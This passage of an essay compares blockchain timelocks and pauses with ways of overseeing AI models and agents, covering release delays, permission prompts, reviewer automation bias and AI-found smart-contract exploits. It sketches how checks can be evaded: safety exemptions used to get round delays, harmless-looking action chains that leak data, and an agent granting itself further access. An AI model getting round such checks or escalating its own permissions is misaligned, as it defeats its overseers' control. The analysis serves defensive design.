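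Two weeks would give people time to test a model before it influenced the next one, but the arrangement depends heavily on Anthropic, which judges whether a model is advanced enough to trigger the wait. A series of smaller improvements might never trigger it, just as several smaller transfers can avoid a delay on very large ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei calls the company's measures experiments rather than permanent commitments. If any change to the waiting period had to wait out the existing period, as in OpenZeppelin's timelock, Anthropic couldn't immediately shorten the 14 days when a competitor released a better model.

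People outside the company who might object also need a way to find out what is happening. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They could notice a problem the public couldn't see, but they would need the power to extend the wait to resemble a timelock's canceller. Amodei wants legislation to give government testers or licensed third parties the power to block both releases and internal training, which would be closer to a canceller's role.

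Suppose an evaluator needs ten days to test a model and then takes the full 72 hours allowed by Anthropic's draft bill to report a danger. With a 14-day wait, the warning would arrive on day 13, leaving officials one day to read it, decide and issue an order. With a 60-day wait, they would have 47 days. The longer wait would also make it easier to repeat a test that gave an ambiguous result.

Longer waits are a disadvantage when companies are racing each other. Parekh says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that alone waited 90 days could lose most of its lead. Competitors can't get around a protocol's timelock in the same way, because it applies to everyone who wants to change that protocol. A waiting period for AI would need a law or an agreement to apply that widely, and even then it might not cover foreign companies.

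Anthropic's wait avoids one problem that timelocks caused at Compound, where the delay held up repairs, because the company can use a new model for safety and security work immediately. But this exemption could become a way round the delay, since an experiment intended to make a model more reliable may also make it more capable. Evaluators would have to look at what staff were doing with the model as well as the label they gave the work.

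### What agents have in common with protocols

Some experience with protocols applies directly to agents. An agent can send a confidential file to a stranger in a second, and the disclosure can't be undone. Its overseers may be asleep, in a meeting or responsible for several other agents. A stop that needs five busy people to agree will probably be as slow in an AI company as it is on a security council.

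Shared weaknesses matter for AI agents too, as they did for Chainflip's validators. If a company uses one copy of a model to check another's work, both copies may misinterpret an instruction in the same way. Nadella wants companies to use different models for this reason, and argues that no model should be responsible for verifying its own work.

The comparison is closest when an agent moves money through a smart contract. The contract can enforce a spending limit or a delay whatever the agent tries to do, and a person can examine the exact payment during the delay. The agent might make a foolish choice or follow a thief's instructions, but a well-designed contract would restrict it like any other untrusted user.

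Most agents can act through a web browser, an email account and a company's internal software, so no single checkpoint covers every important action. A protocol's queue also contains exact instructions that people can test in advance, whereas an agent's plan is usually a description such as "update the customer records". The agent chooses the details as it works, so a person who approves the plan has not approved each of those choices.

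Privacy also prevents outsiders from helping. A stranger raised the alarm at Indexed Finance, and an outside researcher contacted Tether during the Binance theft. Strangers can't read the log of a company's internal agent, and the company often has good reasons to keep it private, including its customers' confidentiality. Its own staff and any evaluators must therefore provide all the scrutiny that the public provides on a blockchain. One advantage of privacy is that potential attackers can't study a pending repair.

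### Approving 93 percent of requests

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. The user therefore gets notice of each action and can veto it, but Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 93 percent of these requests.

The figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests may be harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them harmful, and the user refuses 70. A careful user's 70 refusals could include all five harmful requests. If the user refuses at random, each harmful request has a 93 percent chance of getting through, and the chance that all five do is

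0.93⁵ ≈ 0.70

The approval rate is the same in both cases. Harmful-looking test requests, like the test alarms suggested earlier for automatic pauses, would show whether users can tell the difference.

Experienced users often stop approving an AI agent's actions one at a time. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let its coding agent proceed without individual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with several hundred sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

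Users who interrupt an agent instead of approving each action seem to rely less on something like a timelock and more on something like a pause. This can be sensible, because a user who watches for signs of trouble may catch more problems than one who clicks "approve" every minute. But an interruption comes after the agent has started acting, which is too late if the first harmful action is irreversible. It also requires the user to keep watching, and people use agents largely so that they can do something else.

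Giving people more time for each decision might help less than expected. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. In about 7 percent of cases, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

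The experts were judging images, so we can't use the 7 percent figure to estimate how often a programmer would approve a harmful command. But the result gives reason to doubt that a longer delay will fix poor review. Someone who trusts the AI's advice may use the extra time to find reasons to agree with it. The experts had at least formed their own opinions before seeing the advice, which most users of coding agents never do.

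The amount of work to check is also growing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025. If an engineer used to spend four hours a week reading new code, reading eight times as much at the same speed would take 32 hours. The company also describes agents that delegate hours of work to other agents, so one approval at the start may cover many decisions that no person sees.

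### Choosing which actions should wait

A company can't hold every agent action for two days, so it has to delay only the ones that matter. In a study of agents in practice, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions it examined were irreversible. If that were true of an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, a person could realistically check the eight or so irreversible ones with care, whereas nobody would examine all 1,000 properly.

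The difficulty is recognising which eight of the 1,000 actions are irreversible. The estimate came from an AI model's classification of the actions, which could have missed many dangerous ones even with a small error rate. If software wrongly classed 1 percent of the other 992 actions as irreversible, it would add about ten false alarms, which a reviewer could handle. Missing even one of the eight could be much more serious, so a company should accept some unnecessary checks, particularly for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

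Several harmless actions can also add up to a harmful one. An agent might copy a customer list to make a backup, compress the file to save space, and upload it to a website where colleagues can read it. Each action looks ordinary, but if the website is public, the agent has leaked the customers' details. On a blockchain, a proposal's instructions usually appear together, so a reader can judge their combined effect, but someone who sees an agent's requests one at a time may never see the whole sequence.

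Timelocks suit changes to an agent's permissions better than they suit its actions, because the changes are much rarer and a company can make all of them go through one system. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, points out that a bank doesn't let an analyst sign for money from its treasury account just because the analyst is brilliant. The bank keeps a register of who may do what, and auditors check it. Neely argues that most companies have no such register for their agents.

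Suppose an agent can read a company's accounts, and a manager wants to let it make payments. The company could delay the change for two days, alert the security and finance teams, and let either of them cancel it. The agent could keep doing its existing work in the meantime. Both teams would review one specific change, which is easier than predicting everything the agent might do with its new power. If someone had tricked the manager into requesting the change, an honest colleague would have time to find out.

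Some later payments could still be unsafe, so the company would also need a spending limit and a quick way to revoke the permission. It would need an exception for emergencies too, such as when an agent needs access to a damaged system to repair it. Having the temporary permission expire after an hour would reduce the harm from misuse, provided the agent couldn't use that hour to grant itself another.

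### AI in the hands of attackers and defenders

AI also changes how much time people have to protect the protocols. In *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (December 2025), Anthropic tested ten models on copies of 405 contracts that thieves had robbed. Together, the models produced working attacks on 207 of them. The models' training data may have described some of these thefts, so contracts robbed after that data ends provide better evidence. The models' attacks on those contracts would have taken up to $4.6 million.

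Two models also examined 2,849 recently published contracts with no known flaws and found two new ones, which an attacker could have used to take $3,694. One model's search cost $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract, so the profit would have been tiny. But at that price a thief can afford to search thousands of small or abandoned contracts that no expert would bother to examine, and often nobody is watching those contracts.

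Models improved rapidly after that. *EVMbench* (2026), by OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, tested agents on known smart-contract flaws. The share of flaws an agent could exploit rose from 31.9 percent with GPT-5 to 72.2 percent with a model released about six months later. The agents were less successful at finding and repairing flaws. A defender has to find every flaw and repair it without breaking anything else, whereas an attacker needs only one. Companies have since released several newer generations of models, so today's attackers probably have better tools than the agents tested.

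The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, a set-up error gave them extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network. The result shows that such an attack no longer needs a skilled person at each step, but not whether alert defenders would have stopped it.

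Neely describes a report by Google's Threat Intelligence Group on an AI agent that read security patches, worked out how to exploit the flaws they fixed, and broke into a server with no human directing it. MANTRA had about 20 hours between the public release of its fix and the first theft. If agents can turn a patch into an attack much faster than a person can, a blockchain with dozens of independent validators, or a protocol that has to queue a repair for two days, may have no safe way to publish a fix before installing it. Private distribution and a pause that covers the faulty function then become more valuable, even though both require more trust in insiders.

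Defenders can use the same abilities, especially if they get a new model first. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, helped by the delay to its next model. Parekh adds that the company's own models found many of these issues. Anthropic could choose when to install the fixes. Learning about a flaw is less useful when nobody can change a protocol's code, because its users can only withdraw.

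For a timelock, AI mainly shortens the time needed to notice and understand a harmful change. In the earlier 48-hour example, the veto came at hour 43. If software noticed the change within minutes and explained it in an hour, the total would fall to about 12 hours. Most of that would be the 10 hours the keyholders still need to agree. A faster model wouldn't shorten that step, but the keyholders could, by agreeing in advance on what they would veto and keeping enough members on call.
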